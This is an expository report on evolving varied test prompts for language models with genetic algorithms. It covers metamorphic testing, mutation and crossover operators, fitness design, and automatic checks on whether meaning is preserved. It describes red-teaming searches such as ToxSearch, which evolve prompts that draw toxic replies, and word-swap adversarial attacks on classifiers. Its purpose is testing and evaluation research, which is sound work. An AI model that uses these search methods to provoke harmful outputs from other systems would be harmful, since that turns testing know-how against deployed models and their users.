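# Evolving varied test prompts for language models with genetic algorithms, and keeping their meaning intact

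## Why one wording of a prompt is not enough

A large language model is a program that answers text with text, and a prompt is the text it answers. Testers usually collect prompts, send each one to the model once, and count the good answers. But the answers often depend on how a prompt is phrased as well as what it asks, which makes that count less informative. Some testers therefore write each prompt in many versions, and a few generate the versions with a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection.

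Take a harmless question in three wordings:

- How many moons does Mars have?
- What is the number of natural satellites orbiting Mars?
- Mars has how many moons?

Suppose the model answers "two", "two" and "one". The tester knows, without looking anything up, that at least one answer is wrong. Mars has two, so a test with a single wording would have passed or failed this model depending on which of the three sentences its author happened to write. If the three answers had agreed, the tester would have learned less, since a model can be wrong in the same way every time.

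A tester has to rule out chance before blaming the wording. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt sent twice can get two different answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, switched this randomness off and still found that wording mattered. Across 13 models, rewording typically changed overall accuracy by five points or less, yet for up to 23% of a benchmark's questions, the most common verdict across the wordings differed from the verdict on the original. Overall accuracy hides these changes because answers that go from right to wrong are largely offset by answers that go from wrong to right. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and not every behaviour is so sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to deal with first, compared 262 checked rewordings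 with their originals in four models and detected no statistically reliable shift. One wording would have been enough in that study, but the researchers could only find this out by testing others.

In this report, the target model is the model under test, the seed prompt is the original question, and a variant is a rewritten or edited version of the seed prompt. When there are too many responses for people to read, a judge, which is either a classifier or a second language model, labels each one as right or wrong, or as compliant or not. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) turned 97 seed prompts into 1,836 variants, sent these to two commercial target models, used automated judges to flag apparent failures, and then checked the flagged cases by hand.

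When a language model acts as the judge, its own prompt can also be worded in different ways. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) catalogues how such instructions vary, for example between "You are an expert evaluator" and "Act as a judge". Faghih and colleagues kept the judges' instructions identical across all variants of a question, because otherwise a change of verdict might come from the judge rather than the target model.

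### Testing without an answer key

The Mars example rests on the principle behind metamorphic testing, a software testing method that dates from 1998. Software engineers call a means of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. The problem is severe for language models because a request for a summary or for advice has many acceptable answers. Metamorphic testing gets around it by comparing outputs with each other. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that the tester checks whether the outputs for related inputs stand in the relation they should, rather than whether one output is correct.

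Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system under test, the x's are inputs, R_i is a relation between the inputs and R_o is a relation between the outputs. In the Mars example, R_i requires x₂ to be a paraphrase of x₁, and R_o requires that f(x₁) = f(x₂). Other relations require the output to change. For instance, adding a negation to a yes-or-no question should flip the answer. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, and the most common requirement was that the output stay equivalent. In one failure they found, a version of GPT-4 was asked whether one sentence follows from another, and its answer changed from "neutral" to "entailment" after the input was paraphrased.

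Different outputs show a fault in the model only if *R_i* held, meaning that the variant really was a paraphrase. Much of the difficulty of this subject comes from that condition. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on three models, and the expected relation failed in 18% of them. When they examined 937 of these violations by hand, only about 60% were genuine faults. Changed meaning may not explain all the rest, because the similarity score they used to compare free-text answers can also be wrong.

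Whether R_i holds also depends on what the test measures. Zheng and colleagues propose that a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. That is reasonable with three labels, but if the program gives a score out of ten, the second sentence should get a higher score. A tester therefore needs to decide what the variants are for before deciding how close to the seed they must stay.

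### What has to stay the same

One possible purpose is to measure how much wording matters on average. The variants then represent the many ways ordinary users phrase a question, and the correct answer has to stay fixed because the tester computes the share of wordings that the model gets right. If the model answers nine of ten wordings of the Mars question correctly, it scores 0.9 on that question, and the result is the mean score over all questions. The choice of variants also matters. "My teacher says Mars has three moons. How many does it have?" still has the answer two, but it adds a false belief that the seed did not contain. Faghih and colleagues would discard it, since they instruct their judge to accept only rewordings that carry the same assumptions. With many such variants in the sample, the result would also reflect how the model handles false beliefs.

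Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, so a rewording has to keep the task itself the same. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark for novelty in model outputs, tested five rewordings of its standard prompt and compared how the six prompts ranked the models. The ranking depended partly on the wording. Across the 15 pairs of prompts, the rank correlation, which is 1 when both prompts put the models in the same order, ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

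If nine wordings succeed and the tenth fails, someone looking for rare failures cares about the tenth, not the average. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that even strong open models degrade substantially under their worst-case wordings, and that these wordings are often unpredictable, which is a reason to search for them rather than guess. For this purpose, the misinformed teacher is an acceptable variation, but the intent, meaning what the asker is trying to obtain, must stay fixed. Requiring the "same correct answer" would often be useless, because many of these tests check whether a model declines a request it should decline.

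Moshood and colleagues count a failure only if a person confirms that the variant keeps the intent of its seed and that the response really complies with it. Of the 312 failures that their automated judges flagged, 19 passed this check. A variant can keep the intent of its seed without calling for the same answer. One of their editing rules swaps the group of people that a request mentions, which changes the wording of a compliant response, but they still treat the variant and the seed as tests of the same behaviour.

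If an algorithm tries two thousand wordings of a prompt and keeps the one that fails, we learn that such failures exist but not how common they are. Estimating their rate would require a sample of wordings chosen without regard to whether they fail.

The remaining purpose is coverage, which means drawing out as many different kinds of behaviour as possible. For this, a variant only has to keep the topic of its seed, and sometimes not even that. "Which of Mars's moons is the larger?" is a good new test, although it is a poor paraphrase of the seed. Rewording alone cannot supply coverage, because a variant that keeps the intent of its seed tests what the seed tested. Moshood and colleagues extracted 56 safety claims from the documentation of their two target models and judged 29 of them testable by prompts, but the benchmark prompts they started from addressed only 17 of those. Thousands of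 faithful rewordings would have left the other 12 untested.

However, if variants may ask different things, the tester can no longer compare their answers with the seed's answer, as in metamorphic testing, and the judge has to assess each response on its own merits. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) use this approach for red teaming, which is testing by deliberate provocation. They score every prompt by running the target model's response through a moderation classifier, and the score does not include similarity to the seed. Their prompts can show which kinds of bad output a model will produce, but not that the model changes its answer when someone rewords a question.

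### Three sources of variants

People write the most natural variants, but slowly. In *LLMs for Test Input Generation for Semantic Caches*, Rasool, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compiled questions that students might ask about their assignments and had 52 left after removing near-duplicates by hand. Adding variations written by a language model brought the total to 2,266.

The second source is a single paraphrasing model. To keep theirs from producing the same rewrite every time, Faghih and colleagues gave it small hints to reorder the clauses, turn the question into a statement, or sound more formal or more casual. Such a model isn't shown how the target model responded, so a wording that nearly caused a failure has no more influence on the next rewrite than one that caused no trouble.

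A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each a score, called its fitness. It makes new candidates from the fitter ones by mutation (changing one candidate) and crossover (combining two or more), and repeats these steps until a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out. When the candidates are prompts and their fitness comes from the target model's responses, the search can build on prompts that partly succeed and, over many small changes, reach wordings that no one would have written in a single attempt.

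### Too close and too far

A variant that stays very near the seed reveals little, but moving far from it risks asking a different question. All three sources face this tradeoff. If a model answers "two" to "How many moons does Mars have?", it will most likely give the same answer without the question mark, and the extra model call only confirms a known result. However, Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work in which trivial formatting changes alone swung accuracy by up to 76 points. Such failures are worth knowing about, but they concern punctuation and layout, so a tester who wants to know about phrasing has to move further from the seed.

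Moving further from the original wording is risky because the number of changed words is a bad guide to the change in meaning. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which mean the same but share no words. He also notes that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. Whether "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases depends on whether the speaker meant a sports club.

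The same problem appears in ordinary use, in the student questions Rasool and colleagues used to test a semantic cache. Such a cache saves money by reusing a stored answer when a new question looks close enough to an old one. The cache matched "Do I have to reference in my Assignment 2?" with "In Assignment 2, how many university references should I use?", although the first needs a yes or no answer and the second needs a number. A cache also failed to match "What's the brief for Assignment 1?" with "What do I need to do for Assignment 1?", which most students would consider the same question.

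In practice, testers filter out rewrites that are too similar to the original and rewrites that change its meaning. Faghih and colleagues discard any rewrite that shares 80% or more of its words with the original, then any that fails their equivalence checks. Without the second filter, a fair number of rewrites that change the question get through, even when nothing in the process favours them. Rasool and colleagues told their model to stay close in meaning and showed it each question's expected answer. When they read samples of 100, they judged 80% of the variations correct in one dataset and 84% in the other. A genetic algorithm favours rewrites that change the question, because that is an easy way to change the answer.

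### From swapped words to rewritten prompts

Genetic algorithms came to this field from work on text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as positive and negative. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an algorithm that replaces individual words until the classifier makes a mistake. The algorithm doesn't need gradients, the measurements from inside a model that many other attacks relied on. To keep its edits modest, it uses a language model to rank possible replacements by how well they fit the surrounding words, and considers only the best. The approach is still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack that has to balance two aims, causing a wrong classification and keeping the text as similar as possible to the original.

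In 2024, a method named Rainbow Teaming used quality-diversity search to look for many good prompts that differ from one another, whereas earlier methods had looked for one best prompt. Shelar and Desell trace the idea to an older algorithm, MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate found in each cell of a grid of predefined features. With such a grid, a tester can look for failures and aim for broad coverage in a single run.

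The other change is that a language model now makes the edits. In 2018 the language model only vetted words that might go into a sentence. In Shelar and Desell's system, a language model carries out both mutation and crossover, and writes the new prompt in full. *SpecEvo* (2026) uses the same approach to evolve algorithms for scientific problems. It instructs its model to keep the parent's useful structure, make one concrete change that is likely to raise the score, and avoid renaming or reformatting. Such instructions produce fluent text and allow much larger changes than swapping a word. A single mutation can now replace every word of the seed, so whether the result keeps the seed's meaning depends on the instruction and on what someone checks afterwards.

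## How a genetic algorithm evolves prompts, step by step

In pseudocode, the loop of a genetic algorithm looks like this. Each pass through it produces a new generation of prompts.

```
population = first variants of the seed prompt
score every prompt in the population
repeat
    choose parents, favouring high scores
    child = crossover(parents)
    child = mutation(child)
    drop the child if it fails a check on meaning (optional)
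    score the child
    decide which old and new prompts to keep
until a score is high enough, progress stops, or the budget runs out
```

The way the algorithm represents a prompt determines which edits it can make. If a prompt is a list of words, the algorithm can swap or delete single words, and each change is small. If it is a list of sentences, two prompts can exchange whole sentences. A template such as "How many ___ does ___ have?" allows changes only in its slots, so the tester can work out the right answer to every version in advance, but the algorithm will never find a new phrasing. Systems that leave the editing to a language model treat the prompt as one piece of text.

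The initial population can come from one seed or many. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts its attack from 60 edited copies of a single text, so the tester can compare every later version with that text. Shelar and Desell start their speciation experiments from 50 different prompts, so crossover can combine two unrelated questions, leaving no single original to compare the child with.

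A common way to favour high scores is roulette-wheel selection, in which a prompt's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all scores. Weak prompts keep some chance, which matters because they may contain useful phrases. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025), which looks for prompts that draw toxic replies, adjusts the choice of parents as the search goes on. It normally pairs one elite prompt, which scores at least 70% of the current best, with one ordinary prompt. When the best score has stalled over five generations, it takes two ordinary prompts and one elite. When the average score is falling, it takes two elites and one ordinary prompt.

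A genetic algorithm can also choose parents for their differences. *PhaseEvo* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this, using the same loop to evolve instructions that make a model more accurate rather than to find its failures. It records which test questions the model answers correctly with each prompt, so a prompt that succeeds on the first three of five has the record 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. It then favors a partner whose record differs in many places. Wording alone would be a poor guide, because two prompts can look very different and still fail on the same questions.

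In the replacement step, the 2018 attack keeps only the best text and fills the other 59 places with children. ToxSearch adds its children to the existing population and removes prompts that score at most 3% of the current best score, so the population has no fixed size. Shelar and Desell adopted this rule after earlier versions with a fixed population size quickly converged on one topic.

The stopping rule depends on what the tester wants. The 2018 attack stops at the first misclassified text, since one is enough. Shelar and Desell stop their speciation experiments after 2,000 scored prompts, which lets them compare search methods over the same number of evaluations. Cui and colleagues use one kind of edit until it brings no further gain, then switch to another.

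### The editing operators

The table shows the common mutations, applied to the question "Which planet has the most moons?"

| Mutation | Example | Meant to keep the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Which planet possesses the most moons? | Yes |
| Broader word (hypernym) | Which celestial body has the most moons? | Roughly |
| Narrower word (hyponym) | Which gas giant has the most moons? | Roughly |
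| Deletion | Which planet has most moons? | Roughly |
| Masked-word prediction | Which planet hosts the most moons? | Yes |
| Back-translation | What planet has the greatest number of moons? | Yes |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Of all the planets, which one do the most moons orbit? | Yes |
| Change of style | Hey, which planet's got the most moons? | Yes |
| Typing errors | Wich planet has the mots moons? | Yes |
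| Antonym | Which planet has the fewest moons? | No |
| Negation | Which planet does not have the most moons? | No |
| Added concept | Which planet has the most moons that could support life? | No |

Replacing a word with a broader or narrower one preserves the answer to some questions but not others. Saturn is the answer to both the "planet" and "gas giant" versions above. But "Which planet has no moons?" has two correct answers, Mercury and Venus, and "Which gas giant has no moons?" has none.

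Masked-word prediction hides a word and has a model fill the gap. In "Which planet has the ___ moons?", the words "most", "fewest" and "largest" all fit grammatically, but they change the question. Shelar and Desell therefore show their model the hidden word as well as the surrounding text. Back-translation translates the prompt into another language and back. Shelar and Desell tried five languages and chose Hindi, which gave more varied wording while still translating back accurately. Their style operator picks from 12 attributes, including formality, politeness and length. Their typing-error operator uses eight kinds of mistake, including swapped letters and misspellings based on how a word sounds.

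The last column of the table gives the intended effect of each operator, which can differ from the actual result. In the speciation experiments, for example, a synonym operator replaced "vaccinated" with "pollute".

Splicing, a simple form of crossover, cuts two prompts at the same position and swaps the ends. If the parents are "Which planet possesses the most moons?" and "Which world has the most satellites?", a cut after the third word gives "Which planet possesses the most satellites?" and "Which world has the most moons?" This works because the parents share a word order. Splicing the original question with "What has more moons than any other planet?" at the same point produces the ungrammatical "Which planet has moons than any other planet?"

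ToxSearch has two crossovers that avoid this problem. One splits both parents into sentences and uses a model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then joins sentences from the two parents whose embeddings are close enough. If each parent is a single question, the child may be both questions in a row, as in one example that Shelar and Desell recorded. The other has a language model combine the essence of both parents into one new prompt. This nearly always gives fluent text, but the instruction does not require the child to keep either parent's question.

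Most edits make a prompt worse by the algorithm's own measure. In ten runs of ToxSearch, every operator produced children that scored lower on average than their parent or parents. The average drop was 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all operators but one. The exception, which has the model write a new prompt after seeing the ten best so far, had an average drop of 0.18, but Shelar and Desell compared its children with the best of those ten. Only 2% to 8% of attempts, depending on the operator, went straight into the elite group, but the population improves because selection keeps them.

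Many attempts also produced nothing usable, because the model that writes the prompts refused or did not return a proper question. This happened in about 5% of attempts for antonyms, 40% for paraphrases, and more than half for typing errors and fusion. Harmless seeds would presumably cause fewer refusals, so these rates probably don't apply to tests with ordinary questions.

### One generation by hand

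Suppose a tester wants wordings of "How many moons does Mars have?" that lead a model to answer something other than "two". The tester sends each wording to the model ten times, and the wording's fitness is the share of replies that give a number other than two. All scores in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Invented score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| A. What is the number of natural satellites orbiting Mars? | 0.1 | 10% |
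| B. Mars has how many moons? | 0.4 | 40% |
| C. How many moons go around the planet Mars? | 0.2 | 20% |
| D. Mars is a small planet. How many moons does it have? | 0.3 | 30% |

The scores happen to add up to 1, so each prompt's score is also its chance of being selected in a single draw. The algorithm keeps B, the best prompt, and makes three children. Suppose the wheel lands on B and D, then B and C, then D and B again. A language model combines each pair, and a simple program makes one more edit to each result.

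| Parents | After crossover | After mutation | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, D | Mars is a small planet. It has how many moons? | Mars is a planet. It has how many moons? (deletion) | 0.5 |
| B, C | The planet Mars has how many moons? | The planet Mars has how mnay moons? (typing error) | 0.2 |
| D, B | Mars is a small planet with how many moons? | Mars is a small planet with how many satellites? (broader word) | 0.8 |

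The new population consists of B and the three children. Its average score, the algorithm's measure of success, has risen from 0.25 to 0.475.

The highest score is misleading, however. Spacecraft in orbit around Mars are also satellites, so a model that counts them and gives a larger number has answered the new question correctly. Prompt A avoided this problem because it used the phrase "natural satellites". The fitness function only checks whether the reply was "two", so it scores this correct answer the same as a real mistake. In the next generation, the "satellites" prompt has a 42% chance of being picked in each draw (0.8 out of 1.9), so about two thirds of all pairs will include it. The wording will spread unless a check on meaning removes it.

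### The word-level attack of 2018

Alzantot and colleagues wanted to make a classifier give a particular wrong label, such as "positive" for a negative film review. The fitness of a text is the probability the classifier assigns to that label.

One mutation does all the editing:

1. Pick a word at random, with a higher chance for words that have many close neighbours. Articles and prepositions are exempt.
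2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word embeddings, and discard any beyond a fixed distance. Alzantot and colleagues adjusted the embeddings beforehand so that neighbours would be synonyms.
3. Keep the four that a language model ranks as the best fit.
4. Insert the candidate that raises the probability of the wrong label most.

The algorithm applies this mutation 60 times to the original text to make the first generation. If the best text gets the wrong label, the search ends. Otherwise that text passes unchanged to the next generation, and roulette-wheel selection picks two parents for each of the other 59 places. Crossover takes each word from either parent with equal probability. The parents always line up word for word because mutation replaces one word with one word. The algorithm then mutates each child once. The search fails if it has not succeeded within 20 generations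 or if it has changed too many words, with a limit of 20% for reviews.

In one example, the classifier rated a review negative with 78% confidence. After the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", the classifier rated it positive with 60% confidence. The review still expresses the same opinion, although "the one part I regarded slightly funny" is no longer good English. On another task, the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. Changing just "runner" to "racer" changed its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction".

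The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version, which applied the same mutation repeatedly to a single text without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. Both versions had the same synonyms available, so the gain came from the population. But the paper gives no query counts for either version, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts. On the entailment task, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. The editable sentences in that task averaged nine words, so a 25% limit on changed words allowed two changes in a sentence of average length.

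Alzantot and colleagues also tried to repair the classifier by adding 1,000 of the altered reviews that had fooled it to its training data and retraining it. The new classifier labelled nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no harder to attack.

### GAAP: evolving questions to measure uncertainty

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to estimate how far to trust a model's answer. If the answers vary across equivalent wordings of a question, the model is probably unsure. The paper proves a version of this for smooth numerical functions: the more a model's outputs vary over inputs that should give the same result, the worse the model's slope matches the true one. For text, the rewordings come from the paper's algorithm, GAAP (genetic algorithm-based adversarial perturbation).

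GAAP first picks out the keywords of the question. It looks each one up in WordNet, a database that lists the synonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms of English words. The initial population contains every version of the question that deletes one keyword or replaces it with one of these words.

The fitness of a variant is its similarity to the original question, a(x₀, xᵢ), and GAAP picks parents by roulette wheel:

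P(xᵢ) = a(x₀, xᵢ) / Σⱼ a(x₀, xⱼ)

Crossover splices two parents at a random position to produce two children. Mutation then replaces or deletes one random word in each child, again using WordNet. The next population contains the parents, the spliced children and the mutated children.

GAAP lets edits accumulate from one generation to the next, and it slows the drift by preferring parents that are similar to the original question. It does not try to maximize fitness, because the original question would score highest and the search would only undo the edits. The preference slows the drift only a little, since a variant with a similarity of 0.95 is just 36% more likely to become a parent than one with 0.70. The search ends after a set number of generations, or once even the closest variant has a similarity below 0.7. Two of the three similarity measures that Song and colleagues use are cosines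 rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0.7 on them is a cosine of only 0.4. GAAP draws its final variants from several generations so that the set includes both light and heavy edits.

Their worked example is a question about which golfer in 1982 became only the fifth to win the British and US Opens in the same year. Each of the ten variants changes at most three words: "golfer", "get" and "championships". One replaces "golfer" with the rare synonym "linksman". Four replace it with "driver", presumably because WordNet lists a driver as a kind of golfer, but most readers would think of a motorist.

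To turn the answers into a measure of uncertainty, Song and colleagues use nine variants plus the original and collect five replies to each. They convert the similarities between wordings into probabilities:

P_x[i, j] = a(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σₖ a(xᵢ, xₖ)

They build a matrix P_y in the same way from the replies. The product P_y P_x gives the probability of each wording given each reply, P(xᵢ | yⱼ), which is why they call the approach inverse. The uncertainty score, Inv-Entropy, is

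H = −Σᵢ P(xᵢ | yᵢ) log P(xᵢ | yᵢ)

averaged over 30 random draws of one reply per wording. By their reading, a high score means that similar questions led to different answers or that different questions led to similar ones. The weighting by similarity also gives variants that strayed from the original less influence, so the method can tolerate some changed meaning.

Song and colleagues judge the score by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give 0.5. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, Inv-Entropy scored between 0.695 and 0.788 on five datasets and beat seven earlier methods on each, though on some datasets by less than the margin of error. They obtained these figures with ordinary paraphrases from ChatGPT, not with GAAP, to show that the measure works without the genetic algorithm.

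A separate comparison keeps the measure and changes only the source of variants. GAAP gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on all three datasets and with both models tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. Song and colleagues credit the greater diversity of GAAP's variants, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. GAAP edits single words and ChatGPT rewrites whole sentences, so the two differ in more than evolution, and no version of GAAP without selection or crossover was tested. The paraphrasing prompt was also just a request for a number of paraphrases, without hints for variety like those Faghih and colleagues used. GAAP therefore did better than plain paraphrasing for estimating uncertainty, but this does not show whether its variants are better paraphrases.

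### What the score rewards

In the Mars example, a prompt's fitness was how often the answer changed. A program can compute this easily by checking for "two", but the measure rewards any wording whose correct answer is another number.

If a judge scored the replies instead, the result would depend on which question the judge saw. A judge that saw the new wording would accept a reply that counts spacecraft, so the "satellites" prompt would lose its high score and the child with 0.5 would lead. If the judge saw only the seed, it would mark the reply wrong and repeat the original mistake. For open-ended requests, a judge may look at the reply alone. Shelar and Desell use a moderation score that works this way, and multiply it by 0.85 if the target model refused. Prompts scored this way can drift to any topic that raises the score.

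A third possibility is to reward distance from earlier prompts. The best child would then be the one least like any prompt already tried, even if the model answered it correctly all ten times. If the score measured only distance, the prompts would soon stop being about Mars, so testers usually combine distance with a measure of failure, often through archives or species.

The score can also be similarity to the original. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) attacks classifiers that reveal only their top label. Without probabilities, the search can't reward gradual progress towards a wrong label, so it looks for the wrongly labelled text that is most similar to the original. Alzantot and colleagues instead rewarded progress towards the error and used synonym lists and a word limit to preserve the meaning. As the search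 continues, rewarding similarity should bring the text closer to the original, whereas rewarding error uses up whatever freedom the limits allow.

### Counting the model calls

Each new prompt needs at least one reply from the target model, and this is usually the main cost. With N prompts in the first generation, G further generations, c children in each and r replies per prompt, the number of target calls is

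r × (N + G × c)

A run with 20 initial prompts and 30 generations of 20 children produces 620 prompts, which takes 3,100 model calls at five replies per prompt. Scoring each reply with a judge adds another 3,100 calls. Using a language model for crossover and mutation, with a separate call for each, adds 1,200 more.

The 2018 attack needs up to about 6,000 queries per text, because each mutation tries up to four words on the classifier before choosing one. The classifier was small, and a successful attack on a review took an average of 43.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Large language models are much slower. In ToxSearch, two parents yield 22 children per generation and three parents yield 36, if every operator runs once on each parent or pair. Over 50 generations, that is 1,100 to 1,800 attempts per run. In the speciation experiments, each run scored 2,000 prompts and took 18 to 22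 hours, even though the target model had only 8 billion parameters. Shelar and Desell did ten runs of each of five configurations, scoring 100,000 prompts in all.

GAAP needs fewer calls to the target model because it doesn't use that model to calculate fitness. It needs replies only for the ten final wordings. With five replies per wording, that is 50 calls per question. Taking one reply per wording would cut this to ten, but doing so lowered the AUROC of Song and colleagues' measure when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, from 0.788 to 0.743 on a set of trivia questions and from 0.780 to 0.604 on a multiple-choice exam.

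Evolutionary searches often save model calls by scoring each prompt on a single reply, as Shelar and Desell do in ToxSearch. Because the target model picks its words partly at random, a search that keeps the highest scores will also keep prompts that were merely lucky. Suppose 2,000 prompts each cause a failure one time in ten. With one pass-or-fail reply per prompt, about 200 of them would get a perfect score. Sending the best prompts to the model several more times after the search would reveal most of the lucky ones, and it would take far fewer calls than repeating every call during the search.

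## How sameness of meaning is measured and enforced

In the hand-worked example, the prompt about "satellites" got the highest score because nothing compared it with the seed. Testers can't read thousands of variants, so they need an automatic comparison. Many combine several because a variant can go wrong in more than one way. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Heavy misspelling leaves the line readable but changes many of its letters. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may suspect that someone has changed it.

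Sameness of meaning is itself a proxy for whether the correct answer has stayed the same, which is what many testers care about. A change that keeps the meaning usually keeps the answer too, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to say whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct answer.

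### Word vectors

A word vector is an embedding of a single word, learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Opposites appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which lead ordinary models to place "hot" and "cold" close together. A mutation that swaps a word for the word with the closest vector can therefore reverse a prompt's meaning.

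*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes a way to adjust already trained word vectors, using lists of known synonyms and antonyms, so that synonyms move closer together and antonyms move apart. A further term keeps the original distances roughly intact, so that a word's other neighbours move along with it. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. The 2018 attack of Alzantot and colleagues draws its replacement words from vectors of this kind. A successor named Attract-Repel, from *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), takes into account how moving a pair changes its relation to other words, which counter-fitting ignores.

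Both methods depend on the lists, so an antonym pair missing from them stays close together. The 2026 work on Turkish instead trains a classifier to distinguish synonyms, antonyms and co-hyponyms (words for things of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog"). This removes the need for hand-made lists, but the classifier needs labelled examples.

Even good word vectors represent all the senses of a word with a single vector, so a swap can fit the wrong sense. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler, a word-swapping attack that uses counter-fitted vectors, had changed a description of a film from "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The check also applies only to swaps, because when a mutation inserts "not" or rebuilds the sentence, there is no pair of words to compare.

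### Embedding similarity and BERTScore

A sentence encoder produces one vector for a whole prompt, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors is their similarity. Shelar and Desell turn it into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

d_E(p, q) = (1 − cos(e_p, e_q)) / 2

Here e_p and e_q are the embeddings of prompts p and q. Their threshold of 0.10 for calling two prompts similar corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. A pair at that threshold would score 0.9 on the rescaled similarity that Song and colleagues use. Anyone who borrows a threshold from another paper should check which scale and encoder it was set for, since two encoders can give the same pair quite different cosines.

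Encoders do reasonably well overall. On a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, the encoder in TextFooler reaches a correlation of 0.78, and a version of the language model BERT trained for the task reaches 0.87, according to Morris and colleagues. But an encoder blends all the words of a prompt into a single vector, so one decisive word may hardly move it. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a news summarizer that changed a "Hamas-led" government into a "Gaza-Israel" one, though the distance between the two embeddings rounded to 0.00.

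BERTScore compares the texts word by word. Each word gets a vector that depends on its context, and the method matches it with the most similar word in the other text:

R = average over the seed's words of their best match in the variant

P = average over the variant's words of their best match in the seed

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

This makes it easy to see which words lack a counterpart, but a missing "not" counts for no more than a missing "the".

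Both kinds of measure tend to penalize rewording even when the meaning stays the same. In *Quality Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, Bandel, Aharonov and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a sentence with two related ones and asked which of the two better preserved its meaning. They then compared these votes with the measures on three datasets. The correlation was 0.41 to 0.52 for Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder, and 0.30 to 0.38 for BERTScore, but Sentence-BERT had an unfair advantage because its training data included two of the three datasets. Human votes fell slightly as the wording moved away from the original, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.25. BERTScore fell more sharply, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.51, at least twice as strong as for human votes on every dataset.

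Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, also report that automatic measures agree less with human judgments as the wording moves further from the input, with a sharp drop for the quarter of paraphrases that changed most. An evolutionary search that works well produces many heavily reworded prompts, so automatic checks are least reliable for its most useful results.

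### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. If each entails the other, they mean the same. A natural language inference model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and divides a total score of 1 among entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). Shelar and Desell average the entailment score P_E over the two directions and subtract it from 1, which they call symmetrized non-entailment:

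d_¬E(p, q) = 1 − ½ [P_E(p → q) + P_E(q → p)]

Checking entailment in the second direction detects added detail. "These planets have more than ten moons" entails "These planets have moons", but not the reverse. If the scores are 0.98 one way and 0.02 the other, the dissimilarity is 0.5. When one direction scores 0, the average is at most 0.5, so the dissimilarity is at least 0.5 and any dissimilarity threshold below that rejects the pair.

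An older formula by Qiu and Miikkulainen, which Shelar and Desell considered, counts a neutral verdict as only half a difference. It would give the same pair a dissimilarity of about 0.25 if the failed direction were judged neutral. Qiu and Miikkulainen designed the formula to compare answers, where this leniency may be suitable, but a tester who wants strict paraphrases should count neutral as a full difference.

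Questions cause a further problem because they are neither true nor false. A tester can first convert "Which planets have moons?" into the statement "These planets have moons", but the conversion may introduce an error. Shelar and Desell gave their model the prompts without converting them. When they used its scores to group prompts into species, they found prompts on unrelated topics in the same species. They also warn that the scores are a model's predictions, not calibrated probabilities that two prompts are equivalent.

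### Grammar and perplexity

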